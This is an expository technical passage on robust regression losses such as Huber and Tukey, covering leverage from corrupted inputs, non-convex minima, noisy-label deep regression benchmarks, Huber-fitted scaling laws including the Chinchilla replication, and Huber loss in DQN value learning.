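All these guarantees assume that the inputs are correct. The size of an example's contribution to the gradient is |ψ(r)| times the size of x, and a robust loss limits only ψ(r). An example with an unusually large input, which statisticians say has high leverage, can therefore still have a large effect on the weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and no intercept, and the true weight is 2. Nine of its ten training examples are exactly right. Three have input 1 and label 2, three have input 2 and label 4, and three have input 3 and label 6. The tenth should also have input 1 and label 2, but someone misplaces the decimal point in its input.

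| Recorded input | Squared | Absolute | Huber, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

When the recorded input is 10, the robust losses help. Under the absolute loss, the bad example can contribute at most 10 to the gradient, while the nine good ones can together contribute 18, the sum of their inputs. When the recorded input is 100, the bad example dominates the fit under every loss. The absolute loss gives the worst fit of the three because its line passes exactly through the bad point. Under the Huber loss, the bad example has a residual of only −0.18, while the good ones have residuals of about 2, 4 and 6, so a search for outliers among the residuals would flag the nine good examples.

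Changing the Huber scale would not solve this problem. Dalalyan and Thompson cite a 2013 theorem by Chen and colleagues showing that no combination of a convex loss and a convex penalty can reliably identify which weights are nonzero when an adversary can corrupt whole examples, including their inputs.

Kang and Kang (2026), in *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data*, take a different approach. They choose the weights that bring the model's joint distribution of inputs and labels closest to that of the data, using the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the two, and add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. In simulations of linear and logistic regression, they found the method highly competitive with standard penalised fits and existing robust methods. It performed particularly well with high-leverage inputs and heavy-tailed errors,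 where the performance of traditional methods fluctuated.

They credit this resilience to matching the joint distribution, but their formulas suggest a simpler reason. The method comes in a full version and a fast approximation. For linear regression, the approximation depends on the data only through the residuals, just as an M-estimator does, and its pull is proportional to

r e^(−r²/(2(σ² + h²))),

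where σ² is the noise variance and h is a smoothing width. This pull rises up to a residual of √(σ² + h²) and then falls back towards zero. The corresponding loss is bounded, so fitting one more example can lower the total by only a fixed amount, however large its input. In the example with the misplaced decimal point, a line with weight 2 fits nine points and a line with weight 0.02 fits one, so the lowest total belongs to the correct line.

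The full version also compares each label with the model's predictions at neighbouring inputs, so examples in a crowded region count several times and an isolated one counts only once. This does use the inputs to detect leverage. But Kang and Kang note that the comparisons between different examples can become negligible when the inputs have many dimensions, because almost all examples are then far apart. In that case, most of the protection probably comes from the bounded loss.

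### Losses whose pull falls back to zero

Statisticians have used losses of this shape for decades. Two common ones have these score functions:

- Tukey's loss: ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/κ²)² for |r| up to κ, and 0 beyond.
- Cauchy loss: ψ(r) = r/(1 + r²/κ²).

The constant κ corresponds to the scale a in the Huber loss. For noise of variance 1, its usual values are 4.685 for Tukey's loss and 2.385 for the Cauchy loss. These values give 95 per cent efficiency on clean Gaussian data, as a = 1.345 does for the Huber loss.

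| Residual | Squared | Huber | Cauchy | Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.35 | 0.06 | 0 |

Corrupted labels with β below 1 cause bias under every convex loss, and a loss whose pull falls back to zero for large residuals can reduce it. The equation for the limiting slope c still holds if we replace the probabilities P_IN and P_OUT with the averages of ψ′ over the clean and the corrupted residuals. Under Tukey's loss, ψ′ is positive for small residuals and negative from about 0.45κ to κ. Many corrupted residuals fall in the negative range and cancel part of the pull of the others. The next table continues the example with 30 per cent of labels unrelated to the input, Δ_IN = 1 and Δ_OUT = 5.

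| Loss | Limiting slope c | Clean-function error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.700 | 0.090 |
| Huber, a = 1 | 0.829 | 0.029 |
| Absolute | 0.846 | 0.024 |
| Tukey, κ = 4.685 | 0.873 | 0.016 |
| Tukey, κ = 3 | 0.930 | 0.005 |

The cancellation is never complete in this model. By Stein's lemma, the average of ψ′ over Gaussian residuals equals the average of rψ(r) divided by their variance. This average is positive for any loss that pulls the fit towards the labels, so Tukey's loss also leaves some bias. A smaller κ reduces the bias further. Under the absolute loss, the influence of corrupted labels scales with s_IN/s_OUT, the ratio of the two residual spreads. Under Tukey's loss with a very small κ, it scales with the cube of that ratio, which would bring c to 0.97 here. But a small κ also discards information from clean labels. At κ = 3, the efficiency on clean Gaussian data is already down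 to 77 per cent.

If the corrupted labels are less noisy than the clean ones, the effect reverses, as it does for the other robust losses. When 30 per cent of labels are filled in with the population average, Tukey's loss with κ = 3 gives a slope of 0.57, while least squares gives 0.70.

In a 2025 paper, Vilucchio and colleagues found that Tukey's loss beat the Cauchy loss and the tuned Huber and squared losses when 10 per cent of labels were unrelated to the input and both noise variances were 1, which makes the outliers hard to recognise. Simulations with 1,000 weights agreed with their formulas. Their theorem requires a loss that keeps growing, so they added a very small cubic term to Tukey's loss beyond κ. The ranking comes from evaluating the formulas for a single noise model, so it could differ for other kinds of corruption. In the abstract, they nevertheless describe the result as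 proving that Tukey's loss is optimal compared with the Huber loss.

The possible gain in that setting is small in absolute terms. With unlimited data and no penalty, the equation for c gives a clean-function error of 0.010 for the squared loss, 0.006 for the absolute loss and 0.004 for Tukey's loss with κ = 3.

### Several minima

*Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (2019) notes that a Huber fit is easy to compute with or without outliers. Minimizing Tukey's loss, however, can end at a poor local minimum.

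In the example of the misplaced decimal point, with the recorded input at 100 and κ = 4.685, the total Tukey loss has its lowest minimum at the true weight, 2, where it equals the maximum loss of one example. It has another minimum at a weight of 0.021, where the loss is about seven times as high. A search that starts from zero, or from any of the three convex fits, ends at 0.021. A search that starts anywhere between 0.064 and 2 ends at the true weight, because the bad example then has almost no influence.

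With correct inputs and enough data, this problem can disappear. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017) proved that robust regression with suitable non-convex losses has a single local minimum within a bounded region once the number of examples is of order d log d. Gradient descent then finds it efficiently. They showed that the slope and curvature of the training loss are close to those of its average over unlimited data, so the two have matching minima.

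In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Andrea Montanari and Basil Saeed removed the factor log d. They calculated how fast the expected number of local minima grows with the size of the problem. Above some fixed number of examples per weight, all minima within a chosen distance of the true weights have the same clean-function error in the limit. They expect only one such minimum but have not proved it. Their model assumes Gaussian inputs and noise independent of them, so it covers neither misfiled labels nor wrong inputs.

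The result depends on a stability condition that also appears in the theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues. Suppose the held-out residual of an example changes slightly. When the example goes back into the training data, the fit absorbs a fraction

f = Σψ′/(1 + Σψ′)

of the change, where Σ is, as before, the amount by which the prediction moves per unit of pull. The condition is that the average of f² over the data must be below 1/α. Without a penalty, the average of f itself always equals 1/α. Under the Huber loss, f lies between 0 and 1, so f² is smaller than f wherever f is not zero, and the condition holds automatically. Under Tukey's loss, ψ′ can be as low as −0.8. With Σ = 1, f is then −4 and f² is 16, so a modest share of such examples is enough to break the condition. Σ grows as the number of examples per weight falls, which is why the trouble starts when data are scarce.

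In the main numerical example of *Topological trivialization*, 98 per cent of the labels have noise of about ±0.35 and 2 per cent have noise ten times as large. The true weights have length 1 and κ is 1. The condition then fails below about five examples per weight. At various noise levels, Montanari and Saeed fitted 200 weights to each of 30 data sets, running gradient descent from 30 random starting points. Runs on the same data set ended at the same fit above the threshold but at very different fits below it. The proof covers only sufficiently large ratios of examples to weights, and the exact threshold is a conjecture that these runs support.

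Even above the threshold, Tukey's loss may have other minima far from the true weights, where most residuals exceed κ and the loss is flat. These minima have a much higher training loss, so a user can discard them by running the search from several starting points and keeping the fit with the lowest loss. If runs from moderate starting points still disagree, there are probably too few examples per weight for Tukey's loss, and a Huber fit is easier to reproduce.

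## Tests on real data and in neural networks

Most of the exact formulas assume linear models and Gaussian inputs. Neural networks are nonlinear, real inputs are not Gaussian, and users often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Experiments can show how much of the theory still holds under these conditions.

### Handwritten digits with synthetic labels

Vilucchio and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with features from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They multiplied each image by a random Gaussian matrix and took the cosine and sine of each of the 300 results, which gave 600 inputs per image. They still generated synthetic labels from random true weights, and corrupted 30 per cent of the labels, with β = 0 and Δ_IN = 1. They tuned the settings on the clean-function error and averaged the results over 16 runs.

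As predicted, the clean-function error of all three losses levelled off above zero as the sample ratio grew, with Δ_OUT = 5. Also as predicted, the tuned Huber loss became the same as the squared loss at α = 10 once the outlier variance was low enough. The best scale a stayed finite, because in a finite data set, increasing a beyond the largest residual has no effect.

For Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the fixed-point equations give an outlier variance of 0.60 for this transition, lower than the 0.89 for tuning on corrupted labels. At the transition, the best squared-loss fit for the clean function has no penalty and an overlap of 0.7, which gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. The MNIST features have a different spread, so the existence of a transition carries over to them but its position does not.

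The experiment relaxes only the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. The labels still follow the two-process model exactly, and a perfect linear fit exists by construction, so the experiment does not test whether real label errors follow that model. It may also be an easy test of the assumption about inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues do not give the scale of the random matrix, but with standard Gaussian entries and pixel values between 0 and 1, the angles for two typical images would differ by around 10 radians. Their cosines and sines would then be almost unrelated, and little of the digits' structure would remain.

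### Robustness or smaller steps?

A neural network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples, and each example contributes to a step in proportion to ψ(r). When |r| > a, the Huber loss multiplies an example's contribution by a/|r| compared with the squared loss. *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) attributes robustness to this kind of change in the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

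The change reduces the influence of outliers relative to other examples, which moves the minimum. It also makes the steps smaller overall, which can stabilise training even when every label is correct. Only the first effect is robustness, since a lower learning rate would achieve the second just as well.

Suppose a batch has 31 residuals of size 1 and one of size 100. Under the squared loss, the outlier supplies 76 per cent of the total pull. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shortens the whole step when it is too long but leaves the outlier's share unchanged. Under the Huber loss with a = 1.345, the outlier's share is 4 per cent.

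*Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (2021) tested gradient clipping on the task of locating the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth in photographs of celebrities. Each test used one of five kinds of corruption in the training labels. In some of these tests, both plain training and training with clipped gradients did worse than always predicting the average label.

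The 2026 paper on alternate losses proposes two smooth approximations to the absolute loss and reports that they outperform the Huber loss on a range of benchmarks. Both converge to the absolute loss for large errors, while the Huber loss keeps a constant offset from it. This is one argument for the new losses, but the offset cannot affect the fit, because a constant has no effect on ψ, the derivative of the loss.

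Many comparisons do not separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate. *DiscrimLoss* (2022) trained networks to estimate age from the 23,705 face photographs in the UTKFace data set, with between 0 and 80 per cent of labels corrupted. It used a learning rate of 0.001 for the squared loss and 0.1 for the smooth absolute loss, which is a rescaled Huber loss. The smooth absolute loss can be trained with larger steps because its gradient is bounded, but a difference between the two runs could come from either the loss or the learning rate.

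### Deep regression with corrupted labels

Recent benchmarks mostly compare plain training with specialised methods. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression*, added noise to several data sets and measured how much the mean absolute error on clean test data rose compared with training on clean labels. The next table gives the percentage increase for two of the data sets. ConFrag is the method they propose.

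| Share of random labels | Age from faces, plain | Age from faces, ConFrag | Year of songs, plain | Year of songs, ConFrag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 40% | 32 | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| 60% | 53 | 27 | 32 | 11 |
| 80% | 76 | 61 | 46 | 23 |

Under plain training, the increase is roughly proportional to the share of random labels. The linear theory would suggest this for the squared loss with β = 0, since the predictions shrink towards the average by a fraction ε. A network that memorises wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, so the match is only suggestive.

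ConFrag divides the label range into four parts and trains classifiers to tell distant parts apart. It then trains the final network only on the examples whose labels agree with the classifiers' predictions from the inputs. It therefore evaluates each label together with its input, as the Bayes-optimal method does in the linear model.

Methods that treat examples differently according to their loss gave mixed results. SuperLoss, which gives less weight to examples with a high loss, eliminated the increase in error on the song data at 20 per cent noise. On the face data at the same noise level, the increase was 23 per cent with SuperLoss and 16 per cent without it. A large residual can also come from a correct label on an unusual face, and a network needs such examples. On a face data set with real errors from web crawling, most of the methods changed the error of plain training by only a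 few per cent, so tests with injected noise probably overstate how much the methods help in practice.

The fourteen baselines of Kim and colleagues do not include the plain Huber loss. Guo, Wang and Yi (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels*, include it only in an ablation plot, while their main table starts from the squared loss. They added Gaussian noise to the UTKFace ages at three levels, so the wrong ages scattered around the right ones and β was close to 1. They chose models by absolute error on noisy validation labels. The test labels must have been clean, because the reported errors and R² values imply a spread of about 20 years at every noise level. These are their results in years at the middle level:

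| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 9.94 | 13.07 |
| Squared loss with a histogram output | 8.44 | 13.12 |
| SuperLoss | 8.18 | 11.95 |
| Their method, with extra data augmentation | 7.30 | 10.74 |

The histogram output divides the ages into bins, and the network predicts a probability for each. This lowers the mean absolute error by 1.5 years but leaves the root mean squared error unchanged, so reporting only the first measure would make the result look better. The proposed method combines a histogram with a threshold derived from the Huber loss, which is reset after each pass through the data to a multiple of the median absolute deviation. Because the method also uses a histogram, its advantage cannot be attributed to the Huber part alone.

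The most recent numbers we have on the Huber loss itself are from *DeepGUM* (2018). Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues trained the same network with several losses on three data sets that contain natural label errors. Their own method, also called DeepGUM, estimates the probability that each label is an outlier and weights the squared loss accordingly. The figures are mean absolute errors.

| Task | Squared | Huber | Tukey | DeepGUM |
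|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on clothing (pixels) | 15.80 | 18.08 | 17.88 | 15.63 |
| Age of celebrities (years) | 5.75 | 5.59 | 5.55 | 5.08 |
| Head angle (degrees) | 8.60 | 8.11 | 7.81 | 7.61 |

Only the age data had a manually cleaned test set. For head angle and clothing, the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. The Huber loss improved on the squared loss by 3 per cent for age and 6 per cent for head angle, but was 14 per cent worse for clothing. Tukey's loss failed similarly on clothing. It treated 10 per cent of the images as outliers, compared with 3 per cent for DeepGUM. Lathuilière and colleagues suggest that this explains the failure, because they believe most of the extra images were difficult but correct examples.

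This may not be the whole explanation for the Huber loss. Its scale was 4.685, a value usually used for Tukey's loss, and the residuals were first divided by a robust estimate of their spread. If the residuals were Gaussian, only about three in a million would exceed this value, so the Huber and squared losses should have been almost identical. Either the residuals had very heavy tails, or the division changed the size of the training steps. All the networks used a learning rate of 0.0001, so the second explanation is possible.

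They also injected errors into nearly clean facial landmarks and tested on clean ones. When the errors were shifts of about 25 pixels in random directions, all the methods performed about equally well with up to 30 per cent outliers. For such errors β = 1, so in the linear theory the losses differ only in scatter. When the errors were spread across the whole image, the methods were comparable below 10 per cent outliers, but above that DeepGUM was clearly better than the other three.

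*Studying Very Low Resolution Recognition Using Deep Networks* (2016) corrupted pixels instead of labels. The Huber loss, with the classical scale of 1.345, was slightly worse than the squared loss on clean images and up to 3 per cent better on corrupted ones. It also seemed to speed up training a little, which is an optimisation effect.

Long training can remove any protection the loss provides, as it does in linear models with more weights than examples. In Werner's simulations, the test error of Huber fits with 5,000 weights still rose with the share of corrupted labels.

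### Fitting scaling laws

One of the best-known uses of the Huber loss in AI involves only a few hundred data points. A scaling law predicts the final loss L of a language model from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D (pieces of text) in its training data:

L = E + A/N^g + B/D^h.

Developers fit the five constants to small training runs and use the formula to plan large ones. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it to more than 400 runs by minimising the Huber loss of the errors in log L, with a scale of 0.001. This became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained using their findings. Training runs occasionally have spikes, and under the Huber loss a spike pulls on the fit as hard as any other point whose error exceeds the scale. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (2025) therefore overstates the loss's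 robustness when it gives the usual reason for choosing it, which is that it effectively ignores spikes.

With the Huber scale set to 0.001, most points have errors large enough to fall in the linear part of the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from the colours in a published chart and repeated the fit. The likelihood they report for their best fit to 240 of these runs implies an average absolute error of about 0.0047 in log L, nearly five times the scale, so the fit is close to an absolute-loss fit.

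They left out the other five runs, which had unusually high losses. Adding them back shows how far the loss protects the estimates:

| | 240 runs | All 245 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Size exponent g | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| Data exponent h | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Standard error of h | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 20 | 25.6 |

Five runs, two per cent of the total, moved the data exponent by more than four of its original standard errors. These runs had very little training data for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. This gives them high leverage, and their errors all have the same sign, so the Huber loss gives only limited protection against them. The recommended number of tokens per parameter changed much less.

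The largest errors in the original fit were unrelated to outliers. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging does not move the minimum, but with a scale of 0.001 the average loss of a good fit is only about four millionths, so their optimiser stopped too early. The resulting formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. Their confidence interval for a key exponent was also about 50 times too narrow. Rounding the constants for publication then raised the average error in log L, estimated by the same likelihood calculation, from about 0.006 to 0.018.

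The scale of 0.001 remains the standard choice. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) uses it and repeats the fit on 1,000 resampled data sets to measure the uncertainty. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 0.05 instead. When errors are around half a per cent, a scale of 0.05 gives the squared loss and a scale of 0.001 gives nearly the absolute loss. Two papers that both report a "Huber fit" may therefore have used very different losses.

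Few users test the Huber loss's scale. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried values from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and chose 0.001 because it gave the best R². But R² is based on squared errors, so it should normally favour the largest scale on the points used for fitting. The result may therefore be due more to the optimiser than to outliers. The fit also excluded runs that ended before their loss converged, because including them made the fit unstable. As in the Chinchilla replication, the data still needed to be inspected even with the Huber loss.

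Direct comparisons show little difference between the Huber and squared losses. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) fitted hundreds of scaling laws with the squared loss, repeated the analysis with the Huber loss, and found the same trends. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), both fits predicted runs with up to 1,024 times more compute. On one held-out set, the average error was about 9 per cent for the Huber fit and 11 per cent for the squared-loss fit, and on another it was about 10 per cent for both. The two fits also used different optimisers, and the score was a Huber loss, which slightly favours the Huber fit.

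Surveys suggest that reporting is also poor. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that the papers it covered used absolute, squared and Huber losses, and that most did not report any meaningful validation of their fits. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports the same problem. The two surveys disagree about which of two earlier papers used the absolute loss and which used the squared loss.

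The bigger problem is that very different curves fit the same data almost equally well. The Huber loss is convex in the residual, but the scaling formula is not linear in its constants, so the search can end in a poor local minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) developed an algorithm that finds the global minimum to within a chosen tolerance. On four published data sets, the standard procedure's fit had a Huber loss 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. They then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one. At 300 times the largest training compute, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

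When the data are compatible with many curves, neither better optimisation nor switching from squared to Huber loss resolves the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum still disagreed by a factor of 75.

### Learning values from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high rewards. Many methods train a network to predict the value of an action, meaning the total reward expected after taking it. The best-known example is DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2015 for playing Atari games. Its training label is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of the rewards that will follow, and its loss is usually the Huber loss.

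In reinforcement learning, a large residual may be the first sign that an action leads to a large reward, rather than evidence of a wrong label. The value of an action is also defined as an average, which robust losses do not estimate when the noise is skewed. Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its value is 1. Training with the squared loss gives an estimate of 1, but the Huber loss with a = 1 gives 0.11 and the absolute loss gives 0. A program trained with either robust loss would therefore choose a guaranteed reward of 0.5 over this action.

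*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) compared the squared and Huber losses in DQN. With Adam, a newer optimiser than the RMSProp of the original DQN, the squared loss performed much better than the Huber loss on four simple control tasks and five miniature Atari games. On 60 full Atari games, the squared loss with Adam was far better than the Huber loss with RMSProp. But when both losses used RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to perform better.

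The labels were equally noisy under both optimisers, so the reversal suggests that much of the Huber loss's original advantage came from optimisation. Atari experiments also usually limit reward size, which removes many extreme values before the loss is computed.

DQN does not quite perform Huber regression, because its labels depend on the network's own predictions but each update treats them as fixed. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) points out that the resulting steps do not follow the gradient of any loss. It defines a Huber loss for the whole prediction problem, including the labels' dependence on the network. An algorithm that minimised this loss performed better and was more stable than methods that only clip the errors. A poor result for clipped errors in DQN is therefore not conclusive evidence against the Huber loss in value learning.

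Since then, research has moved towards classification losses. *Stop Regressing* (2024) divides the range of values into bins and trains the network with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, to predict a probability for each bin. The best version spreads each label over neighbouring bins in a bell shape. It beat the squared loss both when the program collected new experience and when it learned from a fixed data set. A version that splits each label between only the two nearest bins did worse than the squared loss, so using bins is not enough by itself.

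Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for the change. They prove that the mean absolute error of the predicted values is a better guide than the mean squared error to how much reward the resulting choices will lose. They recommend training with forms of cross-entropy, which outperformed the squared loss in experiments with linear models. Their proof does not justify training with the absolute loss, which would give the gamble above a value of 0.

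For labels rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the derivative of binary cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw output is the prediction minus the label. This never exceeds 1 in size, so no single example can cause a huge step. The loss is still minimized at the average label, which in the gamble is 0.1 after rescaling and corresponds to the correct value of 1. The Huber loss cannot combine these two properties when the noise is skewed.
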